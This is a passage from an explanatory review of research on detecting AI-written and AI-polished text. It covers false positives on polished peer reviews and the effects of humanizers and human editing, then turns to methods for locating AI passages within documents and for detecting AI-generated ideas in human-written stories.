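| AI, elaborate prompt | The same, plus advice on reviewing | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% |
| AI, from human points | The paper, the guidelines and the key points of a human review | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| Human, polished by AI | The human review | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Human | Nothing | 0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

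With the first two kinds counted together, Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and GPTZero caught 95.8%. Both products were good at separating AI drafts from polished human reviews, but about 3% of the polished reviews, which the conferences' rules would allow, got the same label as AI drafts. Rounak Saha and colleagues checked these by hand and found that AI had added no technical content. In one, "The results is quite surprising, and analysis is quite thorough" had become "The findings are quite surprising, and the analysis is comprehensive."

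Pangram and GPTZero labeled about the same share of polished reviews "AI", but Pangram labeled 75% "Human" and 22% "Mixed", while GPTZero labeled only 10.5% "Human" and 86% "Mixed". Which is more useful depends on whether the conference allows polishing. But a "Mixed" label isn't reliable proof that anyone used AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram on older essays that applicants probably wrote without AI, and found that its false positive rate was very low for the "AI" label but much higher if "Mixed" also counted as AI use.

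The 3% is also an average across models whose rates differ widely. Pangram labeled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", but 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPTZero's rate was 1.3% for GPT-5 and 9.2% for Qwen 3. A reviewer's risk of a false accusation could therefore depend on which chatbot they use.

The prompt mattered even more. When Rounak Saha and colleagues attached the paper, left out the instruction to preserve the content, and gave a generous word limit, models often added new points. In one case, the human reviewer had praised an idea as "well presented" and asked some questions. The "polished" version began its verdict with "Decision: Reject" and included requests for further experiments. Pangram labeled around 20% of reviews from such loose prompts as "AI". Some of those labels may be fair, since AI had done some of the reviewing.

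Reviews that AI wrote from human points are the clearest example of text whose prose and ideas have different sources. The points averaged 163 words and the finished reviews averaged 679, so AI wrote most of the words and probably added some of the reasoning, but a person made the main judgements. Pangram labeled 93% of these reviews "AI". For this reason, Rounak Saha and colleagues doubt Pangram's well-known estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, were fully AI-generated. Some of those reviewers may have formed their own opinions and had AI write them up.

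Other kinds of polishing gave a mixture of results:

- A researcher accepted every suggestion that Grammarly's proofreader made on 100 human reviews. Pangram labeled 89 of the results "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI".
- Translation software turned human reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back into English. Pangram labeled at least 1% of them "AI" in every combination of languages and software.
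- When the polishing prompt also asked for British spelling, short sentences and no semicolons or dashes, Pangram labeled 2.4% "AI".

Rounak Saha and colleagues also ran reviews from the easier set through a commercial humanizer. Before this, Pangram labeled all the AI reviews from the basic prompt "AI". Afterwards, it labeled 45% of them "AI" and 48% "Mixed", so it still found signs of AI in 93%. GPTZero labeled 87% of the humanized AI reviews "AI" and none "Mixed". But the share of polished human reviews that GPTZero flagged rose from 3% to 66% after humanizing, which suggests that it was partly detecting the humanizer. The share Pangram flagged rose only from 3.0% to 3.6%. Pangram's developers have experimented with training it to keep labeling human texts "human" after a humanizer rewrites them, and a small increase like this is what such training is meant to achieve.

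Two attempts to build a better detector for peer reviews had limited success. Giving Fast-DetectGPT parts of the paper under review helped it catch slightly more AI reviews, but raised its false positive rate on human reviews polished with AI from 4.6% to 9.5%. A classifier trained on peer reviews caught at least 99.9% of the AI reviews and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the polished ones. But when the training data left out Qwen 3, the classifier wrongly flagged 11.5% of the reviews that Qwen 3 had polished, and a conference can't know in advance which new models its reviewers will use.

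### Why the abstracts gave such different results

Pangram labeled 3% of these polished reviews "AI", but it flagged between 64% and 80% of the abstracts that AI had refined for Karr and colleagues. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Peer reviews | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the AI model | Improve the language and keep the content | Make it "sound better and more human-like", with at least some changes |
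| What counts as flagged | The label "AI" | A score of 0.5 or more |
| Texts | Computer science reviews of about 350 words | Abstracts in four subjects, averaging 180 words |
| Polishing model | Five models in the harder set | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Pangram version | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Polished texts flagged by Pangram | 3.1% | 64% and 80% |
| Polished texts flagged by GPTZero | 3.4% | 38% and 49% |

The labels could explain the whole gap for GPTZero. If "Mixed" counted as a flag, GPTZero would have flagged 89.5% of the polished reviews, more than its rate for the refined abstracts. Pangram's rate for the reviews would rise only to 25%. Pangram also gave the maximum score to at least a quarter of the refined abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 hardly changed its results for the newer ones. It seems to have given many of these abstracts high scores, so a different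 way of counting would not have brought its rate for them down to 3%.

The instructions probably account for some of the remaining difference, since Karr and colleagues' prompt didn't tell the model to preserve anything. But the loosest prompts in the peer-review study produced a rate of only about 20%, so something else must have contributed.

Genre may explain part of the difference, but the evidence for it is mixed. Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores, and abstracts are full of both. Among the newer refined abstracts, Pangram flagged 92% in theology and 70% in computer science. But even 70% is far above 3%, and in APT-Eval the detectors flagged polished abstracts less often than any other kind of text. The polishing model could easily matter more, since Pangram flagged text polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times as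 often as text polished by GPT-5. The change from Pangram 3.0 to 3.2 may also have had an effect. A fairly cheap way to test these explanations would be to use one study's prompt and model on the other study's texts, but nobody has published such a test.

The results after humanizing are even further apart. Pangram labeled 45% of the humanized AI reviews "AI", not counting those it labeled "Mixed", but flagged less than 4% of the humanized abstracts. Both studies used the same brand of humanizer, but only Karr and colleagues give its version and settings, so the studies may have tested quite different products. They also used different AI models to write the texts.

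### Human editing can raise scores too

A higher AI-detector score after polishing could come from better English as well as from traces of AI, which researchers usually assume are the cause. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) shows this with 135,389 pairs of documents from an editing company, each consisting of a manuscript by a non-native English speaker and a native speaker's edit of it. About 105,000 of the pairs were from 2018 to 2022, so the writers and editors almost certainly hadn't used a modern chatbot. The company let its editors use AI tools to catch grammatical mistakes but banned AI rewriting.

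For these older documents, human editing raised the share that Fast-DetectGPT flagged from 25% to 32%, and the share that a similar detector, LastDE+, flagged from 20% to 27%. The same edits lowered the share flagged by MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%. Binoculars flagged almost none of the documents before or after editing.

Scores also tended to change more in documents with more editing. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the least-edited fifth and by 0.21 in the most-edited fifth. But the amount of editing was a weak predictor for individual documents, explaining at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes.

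The flag rates are less informative than the changes in them. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. At that threshold, four of the 13 detectors flagged nearly every human document. They tested no commercial detectors, so Pangram and GPTZero may not react the same way. Jeong works for Wordvice, an editing company.

The study had no AI-polished versions of the same manuscripts. Including them could show how much of the rise in a detector's score comes from AI's own style and how much from correct, fluent English. APT-Eval and the peer-review study didn't include human-polished versions of their texts, so some of the apparent effect of AI polishing on detectors may come from polishing of any kind.

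### Four categories instead of one score

*Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single scale with four categories, based on whether a text's creator and editor are each human or AI. Two of the categories are AI-polished human text and humanized AI text. A single score can easily confuse these two, even though an institution might allow the first and punish the second.

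Their detector, RACE, uses different features of a text to identify its creator and its editor. To identify the creator, it uses rhetorical structure theory, which maps how the parts of a text relate to one another. In the footbridge letter, for instance, the closed bridge causes the longer walk to school. To identify the editor, it uses the style of individual units, each roughly a clause long. Polishing would change the wording of each clause but would often leave the links between clauses unchanged. RACE identified the four categories better than 12 other methods did, with few false alarms.

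This depends on the editor keeping the original structure. If the parent asked AI to reorganise the letter as well as polish it, AI would have made some of the links, and RACE could misclassify the parent's draft as AI-written.

Zhao and colleagues treat reorganisation as one of four levels of AI involvement. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 edited news articles, introductions to scientific papers and five-sentence stories, working sentence by sentence for light involvement and more freely for heavy involvement. For fully AI text, the models received only the opening and wrote the rest. A text's category depends on the procedure that produced it, regardless of how much the wording changed.

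This avoids a problem with measuring involvement by the amount of change. Zhao and colleagues found that edit distance could separate light from heavy involvement at least 90% of the time, but only with a different cut-off for each model and kind of text. The best cut-off was 0.23 for news articles edited by GPT-4o and 0.68 for stories edited by Claude, so an edit distance of 0.5 would mean heavy involvement in the first case and light involvement in the second. EditLens uses a different kind of distance, but its fixed cut-offs could have a similar weakness.

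When a paraphrasing model rewrites a lightly edited text, Zhao and colleagues still label it "light", reasoning that paraphrasing comes after the writing and doesn't change who was responsible for it. But by then AI may have replaced most of the human wording, and an editor who cares where the wording came from would call that heavy involvement. Paraphrasing also made the light and heavy categories overlap in a detector trained only on ordinary examples, while the fully AI texts stayed more distinct. Adding paraphrased texts to the training data made the detector more reliable.

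The letter that the parent wrote from a chatbot's plan doesn't clearly fit either set of categories. Its organisation came from AI and its clauses from a person, so RACE might classify it as humanized AI text, the category that an institution is most likely to punish.

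## Finding AI passages inside a human document

In gap filling, a person writes most of a document and AI supplies missing words, sentences or paragraphs, such as the middle sentence in version 4 of the footbridge letter. An editor can't tell from a single score for the whole letter which sentence AI wrote. The score may not even reveal that the letter contains AI text, because the parent wrote most of it.

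### How much a filled gap reveals

Suppose the parent asks AI only for the missing verb in "The footbridge on Mill Lane ... in March." The verb has to be in the past tense and, given the rest of the letter, mean "stopped being open". AI will probably suggest "shut" or "closed", and the parent would probably have written one of those anyway. A detector would have only that one word to examine, and people often use it in sentences like this.

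AI has more freedom when it fills in a missing sentence. The sentence has to connect a closed bridge to a council waiting for a part, but it could be about children, shops or the weather. AI wrote "For many families, a simple school run has become a daily test of patience", which contains a stock phrase and a claim the parent never made, that the closure affects many families. Still, 14 words are not much evidence. When AI fills in a missing paragraph, it also chooses the number of sentences, their order and the examples, so its habits can show up in more places.

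In the invented example of dilution, AI words score on average 0.2 standard deviations above human ones, and the detector flags 1% of human texts. Testing only the AI words, this detector would catch about 2% of single words, 8% of 20-word sentences and 37% of 100-word paragraphs. Even these figures assume that the detector is given the location of the AI passage.

The surrounding text also makes AI write more like a person. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) studied this using tasks that Wikipedia editors give to AI. Models wrote the first paragraph of a section, continued a paragraph that a person had begun, summarised an article, or made a biased sentence neutral. The results were closer to human text, in both wording and meaning, than articles generated from only the prompt "Write a Wikipedia article about" and a title. Some of this similarity came from the prompts, which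 for the two paragraph tasks included up to ten questions based on the human paragraph used for comparison.

Four freely available detectors were right about 92% to 98% of the time on the articles from bare requests, but only 47% to 73% on the editing tasks, where guessing would give 50%. Binoculars scored 97% on the articles and 47% on the continued paragraphs, which mixed human and AI words.

Detectors did much better after training on the same task. Two classifiers that Quaremba and colleagues trained separately for each task, language and AI model averaged 85% on English paragraphs that AI had continued. They also did better on longer text. When AI had rewritten biased text to make it neutral, they averaged 64% on single sentences and 80% on paragraphs.

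But this training didn't carry over well to other tasks. A classifier trained on paragraphs continued by GPT-4o was right 92% of the time on that task and about 50% on the other three. Another, trained on the articles, scored 50% on the editing tasks and relied heavily on formatting such as "==", which marks headings on Wikipedia. An editor usually doesn't know which task a writer gave to AI, so the 85% is a best case. The study tested no commercial detectors, and its AI models are now old.

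### Windows, sentences and boundaries

The simplest way to find an AI passage is to score each word and look for a run of high scores. Individual scores are too noisy to use alone, so *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) averages each word's score with those of its neighbours, giving the nearest words the most weight.

Choosing how many neighbours to include is difficult. A window that fits the AI sentence in the footbridge letter averages 14 scores. Widening it to the whole letter averages 31, which reduces the noise, but 17 of those scores are for the parent's words. With the invented figures above, the wider window gives weaker evidence. Lu and colleagues choose a window for each word separately, starting with a narrow one and widening it as long as the new average is consistent, allowing for noise, with the averages from all the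 narrower windows.

The method needs no labeled examples, and in one demonstration on an abstract it identified the source of 94% of the words. However, it sets its threshold by dividing the document's scores into the two most compact groups. Any document with varying scores can be divided this way, so the method would label some words as AI even in a letter that the parent wrote alone. It therefore can't establish that a document is mixed, though it can help locate the AI text in one already known to be.

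Other detectors classify whole sentences. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SenFlow* on 16,000 biomedical abstracts and news articles. They removed about 30% of the sentences, in one to three blocks per document, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2 fill the gaps using the surrounding text. They scored the results by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and AI sentences. A program that labeled every sentence human would score about 0.41.

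Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.58 and Binoculars 0.67 when they were run on one sentence at a time. SenFlow, a detector trained on these documents, scored 0.94. It processes the sentences together and has learned that neighbouring sentences usually share a source. This helps when AI sentences come in blocks, as they mostly did here, but it could make a lone AI sentence between two human ones harder to find.

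The AI sentences also differed in length from the human ones, more for DeepSeek than for Kimi, and detectors used this difference. Luo and colleagues discarded documents whose perplexity changed by more than 15 points, to remove another easy clue. But average perplexity was only 8 to 10, so a typical document's perplexity couldn't fall by that much. Kimi's insertions lowered the average for news articles from 9.5 to 8.2. Some of SenFlow's success may therefore come from clues that a different model, or a careful writer, wouldn't leave.

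A third approach looks for boundaries, the points where the text switches between human and AI writing. This is easiest when there is only one boundary, as when a person writes the opening and AI writes the rest. Methods that look only between sentences will miss a switch in the middle of one. Real collaboration can involve many boundaries. The CoAuthor dataset records 1,447 writing sessions in which people accepted, rejected and edited suggestions from GPT-3. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this dataset is difficult because writers pick the AI sentences they like and sometimes reword them, the source often changes from one sentence to the next, and each stretch from one source is short.

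Bevendorff and colleagues ran a competition with two tasks. In the first, teams had to tell AI texts from human ones, and the best system had an average score of 0.99 out of 1. In the second, teams sorted texts into six kinds of human and AI involvement, including "deeply mixed" texts with some parts by each, and the best system's F1 was 0.65. That is a large drop, but the two scores use different measures and texts, and the second doesn't show how well the system did on mixed texts alone.

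### Who wrote a rewritten word?

Labeling every word as human or AI solves the boundary problem for inserted sentences, but the words in a rewritten sentence often have no correct label.

The parent wrote "The council say they are waiting for a part." AI changed it to "The council says it is still awaiting a part." Three studies would label the nine words of the new sentence differently:

- Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, would label all nine as AI, because AI rewrote the sentence.
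- *MixDetect* matches the new words with the old ones. It would probably treat "the", "council", "a" and "part" as kept, "says", "it", "is" and "awaiting" as substitutes, and "still" as an insertion. Five of the nine words would count as edited.
- Guo, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text*, credit a person with the content words that also appear in what that person gave the model. If the original sentence was the prompt, the parent would get credit for at least "council" and "part".

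AI's share of the sentence is 100% under one rule and 56% under another. Neither figure is wrong, because the sentence mixes human and AI writing. AI also deleted "for", and word labels can't record that edit because the word is no longer in the sentence. The accuracy reported for word-level detection depends on which rule the researchers chose.

### From 0% to 100% AI in nine versions

OpAI-Bench, a benchmark by Bsharat and colleagues, follows documents as AI edits more and more of them. It starts with 15,722 human-written student essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash edited these in eight steps, bringing the total to about 280,000 texts.

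| Sentences edited by AI | Operation |
|---|---|
| 0% | None |
| 15% | Polish |
| 25% | Paraphrase |
| 40% | Change the style |
| 50% | Compress |
| 60% | Expand |
| 75% | Change the style |
| 90% | Paraphrase |
| 100% | Polish |

AI picked up sentences to edit in a random order. At each step it also re-edited every sentence from the earlier steps, so by the final version it had rewritten some sentences eight times. It rewrote one sentence at a time, with instructions to keep the facts. Compressing meant cutting a sentence to 60–80% of its length, and expanding meant lengthening it by 20–50% without adding facts.

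The table below shows the share of individual AI-edited sentences that GPT-5.4 found and the share of whole documents that Fast-DetectGPT flagged. The 0% column shows each detector's false positive rate.

| Detector | Texts | 0% AI | 15% AI | 50% AI | 100% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (sentences) | Essays | 0.3% | 2.1% | 23.5% | 38.4% |
| | News | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.6% | 19.5% |
| | Reports | 2.4% | 0% | 0.3% | about 15% |
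| | Abstracts | 1.4% | 1.3% | 4.2% | 22.5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (documents) | Essays | 16.3% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| | News | 47.7% | 48.5% | 22.2% | 23.9% |
| | Reports | 41.7% | 44.2% | 19.1% | 18.9% |
| | Abstracts | 17.5% | 15.9% | 5.8% | 12.2% |

Fast-DetectGPT's false positives suggest that it was hardly detecting AI at all, although Bsharat and colleagues write that it detects early edits in reports and news. Its F1 scores for those were 61 and 65 out of 100 at the 15% stage, but it flagged 42% of the reports with no AI editing and only 44% of those with a little. It flagged fewer documents as AI editing increased.

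For essays, news and abstracts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged fewer documents at 50% editing than at either 15% or 100%. Bsharat and colleagues found that other detectors also often did worse in the middle of the process. One cause is that the 50% step was also the one that compressed the text. Compression removes words and adds few, so it leaves little AI wording to detect. Compressed sentences were generally harder to detect than expanded ones, even with the same amount of editing. Performance also didn't always drop sharply at 50% when the researchers varied only the amount of editing and kept the operation the same.

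Gemini 3 Flash's results on essays fit this explanation. It missed 38% of the edited sentences at the 40% stage, 59% at the 50% stage, 28% at the 75% stage and 57% at the end. Its two lowest miss rates followed a change of style, which probably alters more of the wording than a light polish does.

Mixing human and AI sentences may also make detection harder. If AI edits sentences at random, an essay of 21 sentences will switch between human and AI text about five times at the 15% stage, ten times at the 50% stage and never at the 100% stage. Half-edited documents therefore have the shortest runs of human or AI text on average, which is a problem for any detector that uses neighbouring sentences to help classify each one.

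These low detection rates don't apply to current commercial products. The detectors were open research systems, one of them trained on GPT-2 text, plus three general-purpose models that answered with little or no reasoning. Sentence detectors that the researchers trained on OpAI-Bench itself gave steadier results. The labels also make the test harsh, because one small AI correction gets a whole sentence labeled "AI", so a detector can be marked wrong for missing very little AI writing.

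### How widely and how heavily AI edited

MixDetect, released in September 2026, avoids that all-or-nothing label. For each word, it estimates the probability that AI edited it and how large the change was if so. The average probability is the scope of the editing, and the average size of the changes is its intensity. Multiplying them gives an overall score:

overall score = scope × intensity

Suppose two letters each have 100 words. In the first, AI has lightly reworded 60 words, with an average intensity of 0.2. In the second, AI has inserted a sentence of 12 new words, each with an intensity of 1.

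| Letter | Scope | Intensity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light polishing throughout | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| One inserted sentence | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.12 |

A teacher who allows AI polishing but not AI-written sentences would treat these letters differently. EditLens reports only an overall score, which doesn't distinguish between them.

In tests on the EditLens data, MixDetect scored a randomly chosen AI-edited word higher than a randomly chosen unedited one 88.5% of the time. The words came from many texts, so MixDetect may have done this partly by recognising which texts AI had edited. Average precision is more relevant to an editor. It is calculated by ranking the words by score and checking, at each point down the list, how many of the words so far AI really edited. MixDetect's average precision was 0.835 when it ranked all the words together but only 0.679 when it ranked the words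 within each text.

Estimating the size of a change was harder. Across individual substituted words, the correlation between predicted and measured intensity was 0.38. For whole texts, the correlations were 0.88 for scope and 0.64 for intensity. MixDetect therefore estimates how much of a document AI changed more accurately than how heavily it changed any one word.

MixDetect reads each word in context, so editing one sentence can also change the scores of words in others. In a set of AI texts that professional writers had edited, word scores fell by an average of 0.31 in the edited passages, as they should, but also by 0.11 in passages that nobody had touched. MixDetect's developers say that nobody should use it as the only basis for a decision about misconduct.

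### Measuring the human contribution

Guo and colleagues tried to estimate how much a person had contributed to an AI text. They had ChatGPT write 55,000 abstracts, each from a prompt containing anywhere from one sentence to all of a real computer science abstract. They measured human involvement by how much of the prompt's meaning survived in the result, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then trained a model to estimate this number from the finished text alone. On new ChatGPT texts, its estimate was within 0.15 of the measured value 98.3% of the time. When the researchers split the same texts into "human" and "AI" at various levels of involvement, four older detectors that could give only those two answers were right between 50% and 72% of the time. The new model also identified which words had come from the prompt, with an F1 of 0.94. Part of that task was easy, because the researchers never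 labeled common words such as "the" as coming from the prompt.

The measure is questionable because it can rate human involvement as high even when AI wrote most of the text. For example, if a person supplies one sentence and AI repeats it before adding ten of its own, the whole prompt has survived. When Guo and colleagues asked ten people to mark the human words in 55 texts, their judgements correlated only moderately with the measure (0.52). The model was also less reliable on text from Claude 3, where 69.7% of its estimates were within 0.15. The study shows that finished abstracts contain some information about their prompts, but its scores are not percentages of human authorship.

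### Long blocks and scattered insertions

A long, unedited block of AI writing should remain detectable inside a human document. Once a detector isolates the block, classifying it is much like classifying a separate AI text, and the leading commercial detectors miss few of those. Detection is harder if the detector has to find the block first, or if the surrounding human text strongly constrained what the AI wrote.

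Single AI-generated words and short phrases scattered through a document are almost impossible to detect, because each provides very little evidence, which the surrounding human text dilutes. Lowering the threshold to catch them causes false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 found far more of the AI-edited sentences in OpAI-Bench than GPT-5.4 did, but it also flagged 8.8% of the sentences in untouched student essays, or nearly two per essay on average. A teacher who treated any flagged sentence as proof of AI use would accuse many honest students.

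Most sentence-length insertions fall between these extremes, and there is little evidence about them. The high scores come from detectors trained on the same kind of gap they were tested on, as in SenFlow and the earlier LLMTrace study. No study here put AI passages of different lengths into human documents and measured how well Pangram or GPTZero located them. The gaps are also artificial, since software chose many of them at random. People are more likely to ask for help where they are stuck, perhaps with an opening, a transition or a conclusion. AI writing may be easier to recognise there than in the middle of a medical abstract, but people's own openings and conclusions are often formulaic too. CoAuthor recorded where writers chose to ask for help, but they were using GPT-3, so a new collection with current models would be useful.

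## Writing by hand from an AI outline

For version 5 of the footbridge letter, a chatbot chose the points and their order, and the parent wrote every sentence. A detector that scores wording should classify this letter as human-written, since a person wrote the words. An instructor who wanted students to come up with their own arguments might still object, and would need a detector that looks for AI ideas. That detector would have little evidence to use. AI affected the letter only through the plan, so no test can find more evidence of AI in the letter than the plan contained.

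### Topics, points, outlines and templates

People mean several things by an AI outline, and each leaves a different amount for the writer to decide.

| Kind of help | What AI gives the parent | What the parent still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Topic suggestion | "Write to the paper about the footbridge" | Nearly everything |
| List of points | The closing date, the detour, the cost of taxis, a demand | What to say about each point, in what order and in what words |
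| Full outline | The points in order, with a note on what each passage should say | The smaller details and all the words |
| Template | "Since [month], families on [street] have had to [consequence]" | What goes in the blanks |

In a letter written from the template, the parent filled in the blanks and AI wrote the words around them, the reverse of AI filling gaps in a person's text. A prose detector therefore has some AI wording to find, and there is more of it when the stretches between the blanks are longer. A flag would still be hard to interpret, because Pangram's developers name templated writing as a likely cause of false positives.

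Of these four, researchers seem to have tested only the full outline with human writers. Rajendhran and colleagues also had access to research papers that people had written from AI-generated ideas, which are closer to topic suggestions. But the writers had developed the ideas so much themselves that neither "human" nor "AI" was a correct label for the papers.

### Training on words to detect ideas

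Rajendhran and colleagues released IdeaLens, their detector of AI-generated ideas, in October 2026. The main obstacle was training data, because nobody has a large collection of documents labeled by who thought of the ideas. Labels for who wrote the words are easy to get, so the researchers used those and removed the wording from the documents.

They started with about a million English web pages of at least 500 words, in eight formats such as news articles, personal blogs and user reviews. Pangram 3.3.2 had labeled every page as entirely human or entirely AI, and they left out the pages it called mixed. Software then turned each page into an outline:

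1. GPT-5.6 Sol drew up a list of discourse roles for each format, meaning the jobs that a passage can do in a document. The 42 roles for non-fiction include "Event Account", "Evidence", "Rebuttal" and "Recommendation".
2. A Gemini model listed the page's ideas in order and gave each one a role and a short description.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro paraphrased the descriptions without seeing the page.

An outline of the parent's unaided letter might begin with "Event Account: a pedestrian bridge closed in March" and continue with "Problem: a child's route to school is now longer and runs beside heavy traffic". In a real example from the study, "a credible fiscal reform package" in the extracted outline became "an authentic budgetary overhaul".

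Paraphrasing is meant to remove the phrases that outlines tend to copy from the page, because a network could learn to recognise human phrasing in them. Pangram 4 classified 8.5% of the text in outlines of human pages as human before paraphrasing and 0.3% afterwards, so nearly all the outlines then looked AI-written, whoever had written the page.

IdeaLens then learned to predict Pangram's label from the paraphrased outline. The label describes the page's original wording, which the outline doesn't contain, so the network has to rely on the kinds of ideas found in human and AI pages. This can work because the same person or model usually supplied both the ideas and the words of a page. Some of the labels will be wrong about the ideas, for instance when a blogger wrote up a chatbot's suggestions. Researchers call indirect labels of this kind "silver" and labels known to be correct "gold".

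Some traces of wording may survive the paraphrasing. Pangram 4 still distinguished outlines of human pages from outlines of AI pages with an AUROC of 0.73, although it may have been responding partly to their content. IdeaLens reached 0.995 on the same outlines. The researchers also paraphrased pages sentence by sentence before extracting the outlines, and IdeaLens classified 98.6% of the pages the same way as it had without this step.

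A control model called ProseLens provides better evidence that IdeaLens responds to ideas. It uses the same base model, pages and labels as IdeaLens, but reads the full text instead of an outline. Rajendhran and colleagues set each model's threshold to flag 1% of 80,000 human pages. If the two models disagree about a document, the cause must be this difference in what they read.

IdeaLens relies on the content of the items much more than on their arrangement. Its AUROC was 0.993 when the researchers either shuffled the items or removed the role labels, but only 0.60 when they kept the roles and removed the content. A smaller model trained on the roles alone reached 0.91, so the arrangement does contain some evidence. An instructor who cares mainly about structure would therefore get little help from IdeaLens, though a different detector might do better.

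### Fifty stories from AI outlines

Rajendhran and colleagues had to commission texts to test the IdeaLens software on AI ideas in human prose. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 50 stories of about 500 words, and IdeaLens reduced each one to a paraphrased outline with a genre, a brief description, themes and 8 to 12 plot items. Seventeen computer science graduate students and academics then wrote stories from the outlines without seeing the AI versions. They wrote in person to reduce the chance that anyone would use a chatbot, and typically spent one to two hours on a story. The researchers called the collection TwiceTold.

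Writers were told to follow the outline as closely as possible, keep the events in order, leave nothing out, and add only minimal details. They kept 94% of the outline on average, but their stories averaged 837 words, and about 20% of the content was new.

| Detector | Handwritten stories flagged | Approximate 95% interval | AI originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaLens | 34 of 50 (68%) | 54–79% | 48 of 50 |
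| Pangram 4 | 4 of 50 (8%) | 3–19% | 50 of 50 |
| EditLens | 0 of 50 | 0–7% | 45 of 50 |
| ProseLens | 0 of 50 | 0–7% | 50 of 50 |

The intervals show the range of underlying rates that fit each result reasonably well. They are probably too narrow, because they treat the 50 stories as independent even though each person wrote roughly three of them.

The accurate prose detectors can almost never detect the use of an AI outline. Pangram flagged every AI original and almost none of the handwritten versions. Rajendhran and colleagues suspect that it flagged the four it did because of character names that AI models overuse, such as Mara. Some free detectors flagged more of the handwritten stories, but they also flagged a lot of ordinary human writing. One flagged 84% of the TwiceTold stories and 39% of the human documents in other collections.

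The claim is false for IdeaLens, at least on these stories. The same threshold flagged only 0.1% of 1,345 human stories from another collection, so IdeaLens wasn't flagging all fiction as AI. With a threshold set for creative writing alone, it flagged 80% of the TwiceTold stories and 0.7% of the human ones.

One reason to expect a lower rate in real use is that the outlines supplied the names, and AI tends to reuse certain names, such as Bellweather for a town. When the researchers substituted random names and places, IdeaLens's average probability of AI ideas fell from 80% to 69%. Names count as ideas under their definition, but a student could quickly change them to hide an AI outline.

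The writers' outlines also came from the same software that prepares IdeaLens's input, so they had the level of detail that IdeaLens normally receives. When the software outlined the finished stories, it was partly reproducing its own outlines. An outline from an ordinary chat might be vaguer or divide the story differently. When Rajendhran and colleagues gave IdeaLens the full stories instead of outlines, it flagged only 3 of the 50. They think the full text exposes more of the writers' own details, which IdeaLens associates with human ideas.

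A more basic gap is that the 17 writers didn't also write stories from their own ideas, and the human stories used for comparison came from other people. If computer scientists with an hour or two to spare tend to invent the kind of plot that GPT-5.6 Sol does, IdeaLens would flag some of their unaided stories too, and part of the 68% would come from that tendency rather than from the AI outlines. The experiment would be fairly easy to repeat with half of the writers choosing their own plots.

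### General-purpose models on the same stories

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose AI models on the TwiceTold stories in December 2026. They prompted the models to say who had come up with the ideas and, separately, who had written the prose. The models had no access to the web or to other texts, and had to list their evidence before answering.

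| Model or detector | TwiceTold stories judged to have AI ideas |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% |
| IdeaLens | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30% |

Fable 5.2 also classified all of the prose in these stories as human, and it attributed none of the ideas in the sample's fully human documents to AI. Pangram 4.1, the latest version of the prose detector, classified 96% of the TwiceTold prose as human. Without being trained for the task, a model that anyone can use can therefore judge separately who wrote the prose and who came up with the ideas, which a prose detector treats as one question.

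Fable 5.2 is unlikely to have memorised the stories, since its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026 and Rajendhran and colleagues released them in October. But the 98% comes from the same 50 stories, with the same names and no unaided stories by the same writers, so it is not new evidence about other genres or looser outlines. Several people, including Rajendhran, worked on both studies, and a Pangram employee co-wrote the second.

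A teacher's results can also depend heavily on which chatbot they use. Gemini 4 Argon was nearly as good as Fable 5.2 at judging prose, but it missed 70% of the AI ideas in these stories.

### AI prose from a human plan

IdeaLens should also recognise a person's ideas in AI prose. In a test called IdeaShift, Rajendhran and colleagues had GPT-5.6 models write new versions of 237 human documents from increasingly detailed descriptions of them. For one blog post about a restaurant, the least detailed prompt was only to write a post reviewing a restaurant visit, while the most detailed one included all 15 items in the blogger's outline.

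In the table, an item counts as kept if the new version contains something reasonably close to it in meaning.

| What the AI writer received | Items of the human outline kept | Flagged by IdeaLens | Flagged by Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of document, subject and length | 30% | 94.9% | 100% |
| Also genre, audience and tone | 45% | 91.1% | 100% |
| Also the main themes | 83% | 86.1% | 100% |
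| Also the order of the discourse roles | 84% | 78.9% | 99.6% |
| The themes and the full outline | 98% | 23.6% | 98.3% |
| The full outline, with instructions to add nothing | 99% | 6.8% | 92.4% |

AI wrote all of these versions, and Pangram, a prose detector, correctly flagged nearly all of them. IdeaLens flagged fewer as the human plan became more complete, ending at 6.8%, not far above its 3.4% rate for the human originals. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 263 AI documents, IdeaLens flagged at least 96.6% at every level, so the length and detail of the prompt can't explain the drop seen with human plans.

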